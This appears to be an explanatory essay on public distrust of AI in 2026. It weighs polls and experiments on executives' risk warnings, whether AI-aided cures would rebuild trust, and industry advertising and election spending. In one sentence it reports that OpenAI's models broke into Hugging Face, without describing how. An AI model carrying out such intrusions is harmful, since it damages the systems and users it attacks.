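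In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) makes a different argument against the warnings, that Amodei's constant talk of safety reassures engineers and corporate customers but makes everyone else think that AI is unsafe. Gioino contrasts this with American airlines, which by the 1930s had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements, because any of these might make people think of a crash.

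That may well be right about the psychology, but airlines could keep quiet about crashes because newspapers reported them anyway. Outsiders know much less about what happens inside a frontier AI company. If its executives say nothing about a danger they have noticed, the public may not hear of it until something goes wrong.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, mostly blames the technology and the people who run it. In *The growing AI backlash*, he lists harms such as damage to education, disinformation, phishing and fake pornography, and accuses those in charge of taking almost no responsibility for them. His explanation is closer to Amodei's than to Baker's, since it blames the industry's conduct. But in July 2026, in *Dario takes it on the chin*, Marcus accused Amodei of tone deafness and of making arguments that "frequently appear self-serving".

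Krugman also agrees with Amodei more than his opening argument suggests. He gives four other reasons for the hostility: employers and companies force AI on people, data centers are a visible reminder of its downsides, technology companies had lost the public's trust before AI arrived, and people associate AI with a few very rich men. The loss of trust is more or less Amodei's own explanation. The two men mainly disagree about how much to blame the warnings.

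### Was Amodei's message balanced?

Amodei's long essays mostly support his description of his message as "about equally balanced". Even in his essay on risks, he writes that he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. In a later essay on policy, from June 2026, he describes AI's gains in biology, physics and other fields, and worries that Congress moves too slowly to keep up.

He made the same case in a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, transcribed by The Singju Post, saying that he and Anthropic had often explained AI's benefits better than people who call themselves optimists. He said he felt obliged to warn about the risks because the world could be so good if everything went right.

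But far fewer people read a long essay than hear a striking number on the news. Amodei gave the jobs prediction to a news outlet as a deliberate warning. The headlines were about the jobs, although he also mentioned benefits in the same interview. He described a possible future in which cancer is cured and the economy grows by 10% a year, but a fifth of people have no job.

His complaint about distortion is fair, though. Ma wrote in Fortune that he predicted AI could wipe out 50% of white-collar jobs, and JawaPos repeated this. Both left out that he was talking about entry-level jobs, which makes his prediction sound far more alarming than it was.

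*The guarded engagement loop*, a paper on how people take up AI, cites evidence that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives publishers a financial reason to emphasise risk. This supports Amodei's point about clips. The paper also cites research showing that bad news affects people more strongly than good news, which supports Baker's reply that an equal balance of benefits and risks may still lean too far towards risk. If both are right, a speaker who wants to leave a balanced impression has to spend more time on benefits than dangers.

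### How opinion of AI has changed

Two sets of surveys have tracked opinion of AI itself, as opposed to the companies that make it.

| Share of US adults (%) | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 37 | 52 | 50 | about 53 |
| Think AI does more harm than good (Bentley-Gallup) | – | 40 | 31 | 39 |
| The same, among those aged 18 to 29 (Bentley-Gallup) | – | 30 | 36 | 47 |

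The last Pew figure, about 53%, is an estimate. It is the average of Pew's June results for four age groups, which range from 47% to 59% in Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026).

Nearly all of the rise in Pew's figure came between December 2022, when it was 38%, and August 2023. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many people therefore tried a chatbot for the first time in the same few months that they heard AI might kill everyone, and the polls cannot separate the effects of the two.

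Pew's figure hardly moved after 2023, when it should have kept rising if warnings were still turning people against AI. It was 50% in June 2025, a few weeks after Amodei's jobs prediction, and about 53% a year later, after his essay on risks. Perhaps the early warnings had already reached most of the people they were going to frighten, but the plateau makes it difficult to blame Amodei's later statements for the public's general attitude.

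The Bentley-Gallup results fit the charge better, at least for the past year. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, even though the warnings continued. It then rose by eight points. Earlier rounds of the survey took place in April and May, so the 2025 low probably came just before Amodei's prediction. Over the following year, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%, according to Gallup.

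AI models also became much more capable that year, and several large employers, including Amazon and Microsoft, cited AI as a reason for layoffs. The share of young adults who saw more harm than good in AI had already risen from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025.

In the years before 2025, 75% of all adults expected AI to reduce jobs. The share was 73% in 2025 and 79% in 2026, so Amodei's prediction can have raised it by only a few points. The prediction may have made people who already expected job losses more anxious or angry, but a question about what they expect would not measure that.

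Baker's narrower claim about data centers does not fit the timing very well either. Fortune (2026) reports that Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all found opinion turning against data centers in February and March 2026. Those polls came soon after Amodei's January essay, but more than half of the fall in local support recorded by Change Research had happened by December 2025. The most widely seen warning came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, said that AI could end humanity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put its views on X alone at 142 million, but by then about seven in ten Americans already opposed a local data center.

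Journalists often treat the effect of warnings as obvious. Axios wrote that predictions of mass job losses were "clearly influencing the bad vibes". Angelo (2026), in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*, blamed such warnings for some of the "widespread angst" about AI. He was reporting an NBC News poll from around the start of March in which 26% of registered voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Neither article gave evidence that warnings had caused the public's negative views. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that views of AI science did not improve between 2024 and 2025, and that people worried most about unintended consequences. These findings matched the media's growing focus on danger, but the paper left it to future studies to test whether the coverage caused the worry.

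### Which dangers do people fear?

In October 2026, a month after Coxon's post, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of hacking from AI and 65% saw a high risk of job losses, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to the poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. If talk of catastrophe were the main cause of the public's dislike of AI, extinction would probably rank higher.

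Amodei says that people "instinctively understand" that the risks are real, which is plausible for hacking. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that July, so people did not have to rely on an executive's prediction to believe that AI could be used for hacking.

Extinction is different because nobody can learn about it from experience. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites Neri and Cozman's argument that experts' public statements raise awareness of existential risks, and that these fears may come more from what experts say than from actual incidents. Warnings and films therefore probably account for much of the 33%, though a single poll cannot show how much of it is recent.

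The effect of warnings is hardest to isolate for jobs, because people hear predictions about them and also see for themselves what AI can do. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The researchers found no clear effect of AI on job advertisements or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to it, so workers' fears well exceeded actual job losses.

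Among people who used AI at work, those who used it ten more hours a week put their chance of losing their job 3.2 points higher, even when the researchers compared people in similar occupations and demographic groups. People who used AI for programming were also more fearful than those who used it for writing. Hartley and colleagues suggest that using AI teaches workers how much of their job it could do. This supports Amodei, although heavy users may also follow AI news more closely and hear more of the warnings.

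However, personal experience can't be the whole explanation. Workers who did not use AI in their jobs still put the chance of losing those jobs to AI at 18%, compared with 25% for workers who did. Some of those who did not use it at work will have used it at home, but many must have got the idea from colleagues, the news or the executives.

### Experiments on risk messages

Survey experiments are better evidence of cause. Researchers randomly assign people to see different messages and then compare their answers, so they can attribute any difference to the message.

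Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments in 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

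People who had read headlines about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is about the same as one reader in four moving up a point while the rest did not change their rating. The headlines had no consistent effect on worries about present harms such as misinformation and job losses, which people considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the experiments, including feelings towards AI and support for regulating it, but not trust in AI companies.

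The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested warnings more like Amodei's jobs prediction in a March 2024 experiment with 2,440 American adults, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, these groups were slightly more worried about unemployment than a control group that saw no date, but their support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income hardly changed.

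Only the 2060 date clearly raised worry about job loss by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than the earlier dates. If so, many people may also have discounted Amodei's timeline of one to five years. But the study's participants read these messages in early 2024, when AI could do much less office work than it can now, and the messages did not come from the head of an AI company.

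*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects. In late 2024, 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy took part in an experiment. Some read a statement about AI and automation from a fictitious politician, and the rest read none. Of those who read none, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how much each statement changed this share and the share of people who mentioned job losses when explaining their view.

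| Statement | Want politicians to intervene (percentage points) | Mention job losses (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |

The balanced statement is the most relevant to the quarrel between Baker and Amodei. It described both possible gains and losses, and still left people more concerned about jobs than if they had read nothing. This gives some support to Baker's view that an evenly balanced message leans towards risk. But the politician also promised to protect workers from AI, which may have done more than the description of the risks to make people think about job losses.

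The statements did not make people more willing to act. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement lowered their willingness to sign a petition about AI by about three percentage points, and only about 3% of all participants went on to sign one on Change.org. This should reassure Baker a little, since he worried about campaigns rather than opinion, and most people who become concerned about AI evidently don't join a campaign.

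Battiston and colleagues also asked people which policies they preferred. Support for regulating big technology companies more strongly or breaking them up is the closest measure in these experiments of attitudes towards the companies. It rose slightly after all three statements, even the optimistic one, so reminding people of AI in any tone may be enough to make them want to restrain the companies.

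One experiment measured trust in AI models rather than in the companies that make them. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared 384 people who saw messages about the risks of relying on language models for health information with 116 people who saw no such message. Those who saw a warning trusted the models less, by 0.45 standard deviations, which means that a typical person in the warned group had less trust in them than about two-thirds of the other group. That is a sizeable effect for a short message, but a person can trust a chatbot's medical advice less and think better of the company for admitting its flaws.

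A longer warning may have more effect, particularly on people new to the subject. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes and answered questions for about 50. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared 89 audience members' answers from before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

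The study had no control group, and the speaker was one of its two authors. The audience was also far from typical, having chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even so, the difference between newcomers and experts fits Pew's surveys, in which concern jumped when most Americans first heard about these risks and then levelled off.

The same pattern limits what we can learn about the past from the experiments. By 2024, even the control groups had lived through more than a year of headlines about dangerous AI, so researchers were measuring the effect of one more warning, which may be much smaller than the effect of the first. They also usually asked their questions right after people read the message, so the effects may have faded within days. Outside the experiments, warnings are repeated for years, and nobody has measured how their effects add up.

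### Does a warning change trust in the person who gives it?

None of these experiments tested Amodei's claim that honesty about risks is at least as good for public trust as downplaying them, because none compared an AI executive's warning with the same warning from someone else and then measured what people thought of the executive.

Either result is plausible. People tend to believe a speaker who says something against his own interest, and a chief executive who calls his product dangerous seems to be doing that. But people who share Krugman's view would hear the same words as a boast about how powerful the product is. Others may believe the warning and therefore trust Amodei less, since he is still building the product.

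The polls that rate AI leaders by name do not settle whether warnings turned the public against AI. Amodei and Altman have both warned about AI, but CNBC's poll and the Veleonis poll ranked them in opposite orders.

A fairly simple experiment could test his claim. Researchers could show one group a video of Amodei warning about job losses, a second a video of him talking only about cures, and a third the same warning from a scientist with no stake in the industry. They could then ask everyone whether Amodei cares about people like them, and ask again a month later. Menon and Zhang needed fewer than 2,500 people for a study with four groups, so cost probably wouldn't prevent this one.

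## Would curing a disease win back trust?

A cure for a major disease would probably improve people's opinion of AI, but it might do little for their trust in AI companies. The drug industry has been curing diseases for decades, and fewer than three in ten Americans think well of it. Anthropic's own drugs are at least two years away from human trials.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei argues that "actually curing cancer" would win back trust because people now take promises of cures for deception, but can see for themselves whether a cure works. That is plausible, but it only shows that a cure would convince people that AI companies can cure diseases and were telling the truth about it. The suspicion he described was about whether companies mean well. He therefore also assumes, without saying so, that people who see a company do something impressive will conclude that it is on their side.

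Curing cancer would probably not show that a company cares about patients, because a cure would be enormously profitable. A company that cared only about money would want to find one just as much. People would learn more about a company's motives from something that cost it money, such as selling the cure cheaply.

Amodei could reply that AI can become popular without anyone trusting Anthropic's motives, much as people like computers while distrusting large technology companies. Someone familiar with Anthropic's biology work told Reuters that the company wants to tackle neglected diseases before its staff and the public stop believing that AI justifies the loss of jobs and possibly of lives (Business Standard, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*). This makes a cure sound like compensation, which people can accept from a company they don't trust.

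### The drug industry's reputation

Angel Brodin of OpenAI offered the drug industry as a counterexample to Amodei's claim, as Business Insider first reported. The industry is a good test because hardly anyone doubts that drug companies can make medicines that work. The table shows how Americans rated the industry each August, according to Gallup.

| Year | Positive view (%) | Negative view (%) |
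|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 35 | 45 |
| 2014 | 40 | 36 |
| 2016 | 28 | 51 |
| 2019 | 27 | 58 |
| 2020 | 34 | 49 |
| 2021 | 31 | 51 |
| 2022 | 25 | 58 |
| 2023 | 18 | 60 |
| 2024 | 20 | 61 |
| 2025 | 28 | about 60 |

The 28% for 2025 comes from Idaho Farm Bureau's *Farming again leads national Gallup poll* and matches the eight-point rise Gallup reported that year. Gallup does not appear to have published a rating for 2026.

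The COVID-19 vaccines did the industry's reputation no lasting good. Its rating rose by seven points in August 2020, four months before Americans could get a vaccine outside a trial. By August 2021 most adults had had at least one dose, and the rating was three points lower than a year earlier. The margin of error is six points, so the drop may be chance, but there is no sign of the jump we would expect after a company delivers if Amodei were right.

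Party politics explains much of what happened next. Gallup's *Retail, Pharmaceutical Industries Slip in Public Esteem* reports that 45% of Republicans viewed the pharmaceutical industry positively in 2020, when it was working with the Trump administration to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. By 2023 13% did, after leading conservatives had spent much of the previous year criticising the industry and its vaccines. The partial recovery in 2025 came after Trump returned to office, when Republicans' average rating of all industries rose by nine points.

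The pharmaceutical industry was also unpopular before the pandemic. In 2019 it had the worst rating of the 25 sectors in Gallup's poll, the Center for Biosimilars reported. People had reasons to dislike it that were unrelated to whether medicines work, including high prices and some companies' part in the opioid crisis.

The comparison therefore shows that an industry can save many lives and stay unpopular. The vaccines may still have earned the industry some trust, because its rating might have fallen further without them. A vaccine may also be a poor model for a cure. Someone who never catches a disease can't tell whether the vaccine was the reason, and many Americans resented employers and officials who told them to get vaccinated. A cancer patient who recovers knows the danger she was in, and probably asked for the treatment.

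### A cure that came too late for Amodei's father

Hepatitis C is a fairer test, and it is Amodei's own example. The drugs that came too late to save his father included sofosbuvir, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*. Sofosbuvir went on sale in the United States in December 2013. It cured a common and sometimes fatal disease, and nobody was required to take it.

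Its maker, Gilead, charged $1,000 a pill, or $84,000 for a standard 12-week course. About three million Americans had the disease, so treating all of them at that price would have cost roughly $250 billion. Many insurers and state health programmes paid only for the sickest patients, at least until competition brought prices down.

The drug industry's rating went from 35% in August 2013 to 40% in August 2014, a rise small enough to be chance. Two years later it was 28%. Gilead was one reason, and Martin Shkreli was another. In September 2015, his company raised the price of an old drug for a parasitic infection from $13.50 to $750 a pill, which made him one of the most hated businessmen in the country. AJMC, a publisher of medical news, quotes a Gallup analyst who blamed "constantly rising prices" and a presidential campaign in which politicians attacked drug companies. So while the industry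 was curing hepatitis C, the public argument was mostly about its prices.

### When benefits did raise trust

The best evidence for Amodei is that the share of Democrats with a positive view of drug companies rose from 23% to 38% in 2021, the year the vaccines arrived, according to Gallup. Democrats' average rating of all industries rose by only four points, so most of the gain was specific to drug companies. Some of it may have come because Democrats were pleased that a Democratic president was now in charge of distributing the vaccines. By 2023 their rating of drug companies had fallen slightly below its 2001 to 2019 average of 31%.

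Hospitals and doctors got a bigger boost that also faded. Positive views of the healthcare industry jumped from 38% to 51% in 2020, when its staff were treating COVID-19 patients at some risk to themselves, and fell to 36% a year later. Views of farming and groceries also rose and fell, though less steeply. People seem to think better of an industry when they can see it helping in an emergency, but they go back to their old opinion once the emergency feels less urgent.

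Gallup's figures also include slower and more lasting recoveries. Only 24% of Americans viewed the car industry positively in 2009, the year General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt, but 56% did in 2017. Banks went from 25% in 2012 to 50% in 2019. Neither industry achieved anything comparable to curing cancer in those years. The economy improved, and people had fewer new reasons to be angry with the two industries. This is mildly encouraging for AI companies because a bad reputation need not last, but it suggests that going years without angering people may matter more than a single major achievement.

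### How near is a cure?

Amodei estimates that AI could make biology advance at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. News reports often omit that, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, he counts those five to ten years from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he thought could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. If it did arrive in 2026, his estimate would put cures for most diseases between 2031 and 2036.

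He has since become less cautious. Kalinic reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* that Anthropic released a 42-minute video for investors on 10 November, nine days before its shares were due to start trading. In it, Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in less than a decade". In August he had written that most people find such talk deceptive, and had promised to wait for real results. By his own argument, the video can only have increased people's distrust. Gary Marcus said it contained overpromises "that would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush". Holmes founded Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company.

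Drug company executives doubt these timelines too. Dave Ricks, the head of Eli Lilly, wrote that such progress would be amazing but was "not likely", because much of biology is still unknown and human trials take a long time. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, used the phrase "complete BS". Kalinic applies the phrase to Amodei's prediction, but Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It* reports that Leiden was recalling a talk with an unnamed technology leader, who had claimed that AI would cure 90% of diseases in seven years. Leiden also said that Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds, and that none had produced a working drug on its own. That is useful evidence about the tools Vertex tried, but less useful for judging the newest models, because models have improved quickly.

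Trials limit how much AI can speed up drug development. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and test in the laboratory, then eight years to get through human trials and official review. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4, a useful but modest gain. AI could achieve more by choosing better candidates. If three in ten drugs that entered trials succeeded instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would yield three times as many medicines, even at the same speed.

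Choosing better candidates requires data about what happens in the human body, and Fidji Simo, an adviser to OpenAI, thinks the real shortage is of this data. She wrote that she disagrees with Amodei on most things but that his line about actually curing cancer was "spot on". She complained that people draw "a straight line from smarter models → cures" and forget how much infrastructure is missing in between (quoted in The Indian Express, 2026). She considers the missing infrastructure a bigger obstacle than regulation. Without it, she warned, the world could have superintelligent AI but an incomplete picture of human biology, which would delay the cures by years.

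Simo has an interest in this argument, since Benzinga's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment* identifies her as a founder of a biology company. But the point is sound. However clever a model is, it can't work out from published papers how a patient's immune system will react to a new molecule if nobody has measured anything similar. Anthropic seems to agree, at least in part. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told Reuters that the final test in biology would be real laboratory work for some time yet, and confirmed that the company has a laboratory of its own in the San Francisco Bay Area. (A spokesperson added that the laboratory is not specifically for discovering drugs.)

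### What AI has done for medicine so far

By December 2026, AI had helped to design several drugs that were in human trials. One of the most advanced is zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis, which causes itchy, scaly skin. In its two main trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. Takeda, which owns the drug, says the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide in the first quarter of 2027 whether to approve it.

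It is debatable whether AI discovered zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that some people will probably call the first AI-discovered drug if the FDA approves it. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, used software from Schrödinger that mostly simulates the physics of molecules, with machine learning to speed up the search. The pill also controls psoriasis rather than curing it. AI had a larger part in the discovery of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, because Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost a little.

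Anthropic's own work is at a much earlier stage. In 2026 it paid about $400 million in shares for Coefficient Bio, an eight-month-old company with fewer than ten employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic drops 400 million in shares on an eight-month-old AI pharma startup*. In July it bought Mithril Medicine, which had a staff of one. Mithril's founder, Cody Tranbarger, had used Claude to coordinate experiments at 11 outside laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026) reports that Mithril's two projects, both on rare forms of muscular dystrophy, became Anthropic's first drug programmes.

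The more advanced project concerns a disease in which a faulty gene weakens the links between muscle fibres and the tissue around them. Mithril designed antibodies that attach to both and connect them. At about six weeks old, seven mice given one version were nearly twice as strong as four untreated mice on two measures. This is promising but weak evidence. The researchers assigned the treatment by litter instead of at random, and they tested the treated mice at least four months after the untreated ones, having moved the colony in between. Differences between the litters or the new housing could explain some of the result.

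Anthropic hopes to be ready for human trials at the end of 2028 at the earliest. Kalinic quotes an X user's figure that the 20 newest drugs took an average of 14 years to go from the first human test to approval. If Mithril's drug took half that time, it would reach patients around the end of 2035, close to the end of Amodei's ten years. Most drugs fail in trials, so it may never reach patients.

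Claude may help patients sooner by speeding up other companies' work. 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药* describes results from several of Anthropic's six partners. At Enveda, Claude checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents and found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, plus seven they had missed. Review time fell from more than 25 hours to less than three. At Divergence Labs, which works on food allergies, Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month. In early screening, three did better than the standard drug at removing from immune cells the molecule that triggers allergic reactions.

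Claude also makes mistakes in this work. Mithril's team reviewed six of its errors and found that at least three had reached outside laboratories, in emails that people had edited and sent. Two of those, about production data, went unnoticed for more than four days. None seems to have harmed anyone, but similar mistakes in a human trial could be dangerous.

### Who would get the credit?

If AI helps cure a disease, patients may not connect the cure with an AI company. Takeda bought zasocitinib from Nimbus for $4 billion up front, as BioWorld's *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial* reports, and patients will see Takeda's name on the box. Anthropic works with Sanofi, Novo Nordisk, AbbVie and Bristol Myers Squibb. Few people will credit Claude if one of these companies sells a cure that reached patients two years early because Claude drafted the paperwork.

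AI had already helped to save lives before ChatGPT came out, without any obvious effect on what the public thought of AI. In February 2020, the British company BenevolentAI used AI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug that Eli Lilly already sold, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Trials later found that the drug reduced deaths among hospital patients, and the FDA approved it for that use in 2022.

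Patients may give most of the credit for a cure to the people who treat them. Rozansky (2026), in *Public Confidence in One’s Own Healthcare Provider Remains High*, reports that Americans still have high confidence in their own healthcare providers, although their confidence in the country's health institutions has fallen since the start of Trump's second term. Nurses have led Gallup's ratings of honesty and ethics for more than two decades. Patients can judge in person whether a nurse cares about them, which is difficult to do with a company.

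Anthropic could get more of the credit by developing drugs itself, as it is now doing with Mithril's. But it would then have to make the decisions that have made drug companies unpopular, such as what to charge and which patients to supply first.

### Would price decide the public's view?

The price of the cure would probably matter a great deal. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), 69% of adults were very concerned about the cost of healthcare, compared with 50% about the role of AI in the economy. In Stagwell's *August Harvard CAPS / Harris Poll* (2026), 84% of voters supported lowering prescription drug prices, more than supported any of the other 12 Trump policies in the poll. An expensive cure from an AI company would combine high healthcare costs with AI, and many Americans already resent both.

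People's views of an industry can closely follow its prices, as they have with oil. Only 15% of Americans viewed oil and gas companies positively in August 2008, just after petrol prices had reached a record. In 2020, when petrol was cheap, 43% did, though the product was the same and the companies weren't treating people noticeably better. But a low price isn't enough by itself to improve an industry's reputation, because the COVID-19 vaccines were free to Americans and the drug industry's rating still fell.

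Anthropic's choice of diseases may do more for its reputation than a cure for cancer would. Kauderer-Abrams said in June that the company would do early research in areas that traditional drug companies don't find financially attractive. Spending money on such research is better evidence of goodwill than pursuing a cancer drug that could earn billions, particularly if Anthropic also keeps the price of any resulting treatment low. But rare diseases affect few families, so most Americans would hear about a cure only from the news or from Anthropic.

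## Can advertising and promises to communities change minds?

Technology companies advertised AI and data centers throughout 2025 and 2026, while Americans' opinion of both got worse. Promises to pay for electricity and protect water address real complaints. They would probably persuade more people if someone could enforce them, but there is little evidence from actual towns.

### Advertising

Meta spent $6.4 million in the last months of 2025 on advertisements promoting data centers, according to LatestLY's *Meta Platforms Spends USD 6.4 Million on Ad Campaign To Win Support* (2026). The advertisements featured Altoona, Iowa, and Los Lunas, New Mexico, where Meta already has data centers, and suggested that data center jobs kept people from moving away. Futurism's *You Will Laugh Out Loud When You Hear What the Tech Industry* reports that Amazon ran a similar campaign in Virginia, telling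 viewers that data centers "connect us to the entire world".

Meta's campaign cost about two cents per American, so its failure to reverse public opinion is weak evidence of what a bigger campaign could do. Marketing analysts also told The New York Times that Meta was probably trying to influence lawmakers as well as residents, which would explain why the advertisements ran in Washington and in Sacramento, California's capital.

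In Virginia, the industry-backed group Virginia Connects spent at least $700,000 on digital marketing that promised clean energy, jobs and lower electricity bills. But 73% of Virginians blame data centers for rising electricity costs, according to EnviroLink's *Tech giants launch multi-million dollar pr campaign to counter growing opposition* (2026). Promising lower bills is risky because people can check the claim every month.

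Build American AI began a larger campaign in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas around the end of August 2026. The group's backers include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads About How AI Data Centers Are Actually Good*, the group put the cost in the "millions of dollars" and described its opponents as "the loudest and most extreme voices". But by then about six in ten Americans opposed a data center in their area.

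Two months later, voters in Ohio and Kansas approved every local limit on data centers that appeared on their ballots. The advertisements may still have narrowed the margins. Nobody appears to have compared places where the campaign ran with similar places where it did not.

Political advertising on social media also turned against data centers. Pew Research Center's *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (2026) analysed 20,751 political advertisements that mentioned data centers between January and late October. The share supporting data centers fell from 42% in January to 3% in October, while the share criticising them rose from 31% to 57%. Almost half of the critical advertisements in the last three months of that period mentioned the corporate interests behind data centers, about twice the share among supportive ones.

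These percentages count advertisements rather than money and leave out television, where an industry with a large budget can reach more people. If the industry ran a few expensive advertisements and its opponents ran many cheap ones, it may still have heavily outspent them, as the campaign group Data Center Resistance says.

Meta tried again in October with an overview in which Tom Shaw, an online creator, answered worries about water, energy bills and local jobs (Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes post to counter data center concerns*). Companies often hire creators hoping that people will trust them more than executives, though viewers may trust them less once they know the company published the post.

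### Zuckerberg's manifesto

Baker wanted Amodei to be a more positive advocate for AI. Mark Zuckerberg had tried something similar five days before Amodei's post, in a 6,500-word letter called *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that no single superintelligent system could reflect everyone's values, so companies should distribute advanced AI widely to let people, governments and rival AI systems keep one another in check. He also acknowledged risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI escaping human control, according to *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (Sunnetci, 2026).

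Zuckerberg was much more optimistic than Amodei about work. He rejected the idea that AI would leave "fewer jobs overall" and predicted more companies with fewer employees each, according to Griffin and Wagner's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*. On the same day, Meta released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so it offered people something they could use as well as an argument.

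Several technology journalists were hostile to the letter. Benedict Collins wrote in TechRadar's *I read Mark Zuckerberg's 'The Future is for Everyone' AI manifesto* that it "almost drove me insane". Russell Brandom of TechCrunch, quoted by Common Dreams, thought the letter showed "over and over again how the trust was lost in the first place". He argued that people judge Zuckerberg's promises about AI by their experience of social media, and he found Zuckerberg's lack of concern worrying.

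Journalists' reactions may not match the public's, and few people read 6,500 words from a chief executive. But Brandom's explanation is plausible, and it is a problem for Baker's advice. If people discount good news from someone they distrust, an optimistic message from Zuckerberg may achieve little. Amodei might do better because he has a record of admitting risks, but an abrupt change of tone would put that record in doubt.

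### Do positive messages work in tests?

In surveys, people often say that a good argument for data centers makes them more supportive. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports that in a May poll of 1,010 registered voters, 37% said they had become more supportive and 6% less supportive after hearing that modern data centers recycle their cooling water for up to ten years. Arguments about lower property taxes and jobs for electricians did about as well, and the argument that China might otherwise win the AI race did slightly worse.

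The Rainey Center concluded that the opposition is built on misinformation and "crumbles when voters get the facts". The poll does not support such a strong conclusion, since it relied on people's own reports of being persuaded. Voters also didn't hear opponents reply, which they would in a real campaign.

Some of the "facts" were wrong, too. The most successful argument with voters was that there had been "a lot of lies" about data centers and that new ones bring their own power instead of drawing on the grid. Some do, but OpenAI's planned data center in Effingham County, Georgia, will buy its electricity from the local utility. A company that used this argument there would give its opponents an example of the industry misleading people.

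In the randomised experiment by Battiston and colleagues, an optimistic statement shifted opinion by less than three percentage points. The experiment was about automation rather than data centers, but it is better evidence of what optimism can do than people's own reports of what would change their minds, and it suggests that the real effects are much smaller.

Reassurance about jobs did not reduce concern about AI even in the Rainey Center's poll. Pollsters told voters, for example, that unemployment had remained around 4% and that most of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. The share of voters more concerned than excited about AI was 57% before the questions about AI and jobs and 59% after them.

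### Money in the 2026 elections

The industry also spent heavily on elections. Its main group, Leading the Future, is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise unlimited sums to support or attack candidates. It wants light federal rules in place of state laws. Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz were among the donors who gave it $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

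A rival group, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Its fundraising arm had raised $80 million. Amodei may have rejected a glitzy marketing campaign, but his company, Anthropic, contributed about $40 million of that money.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
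| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

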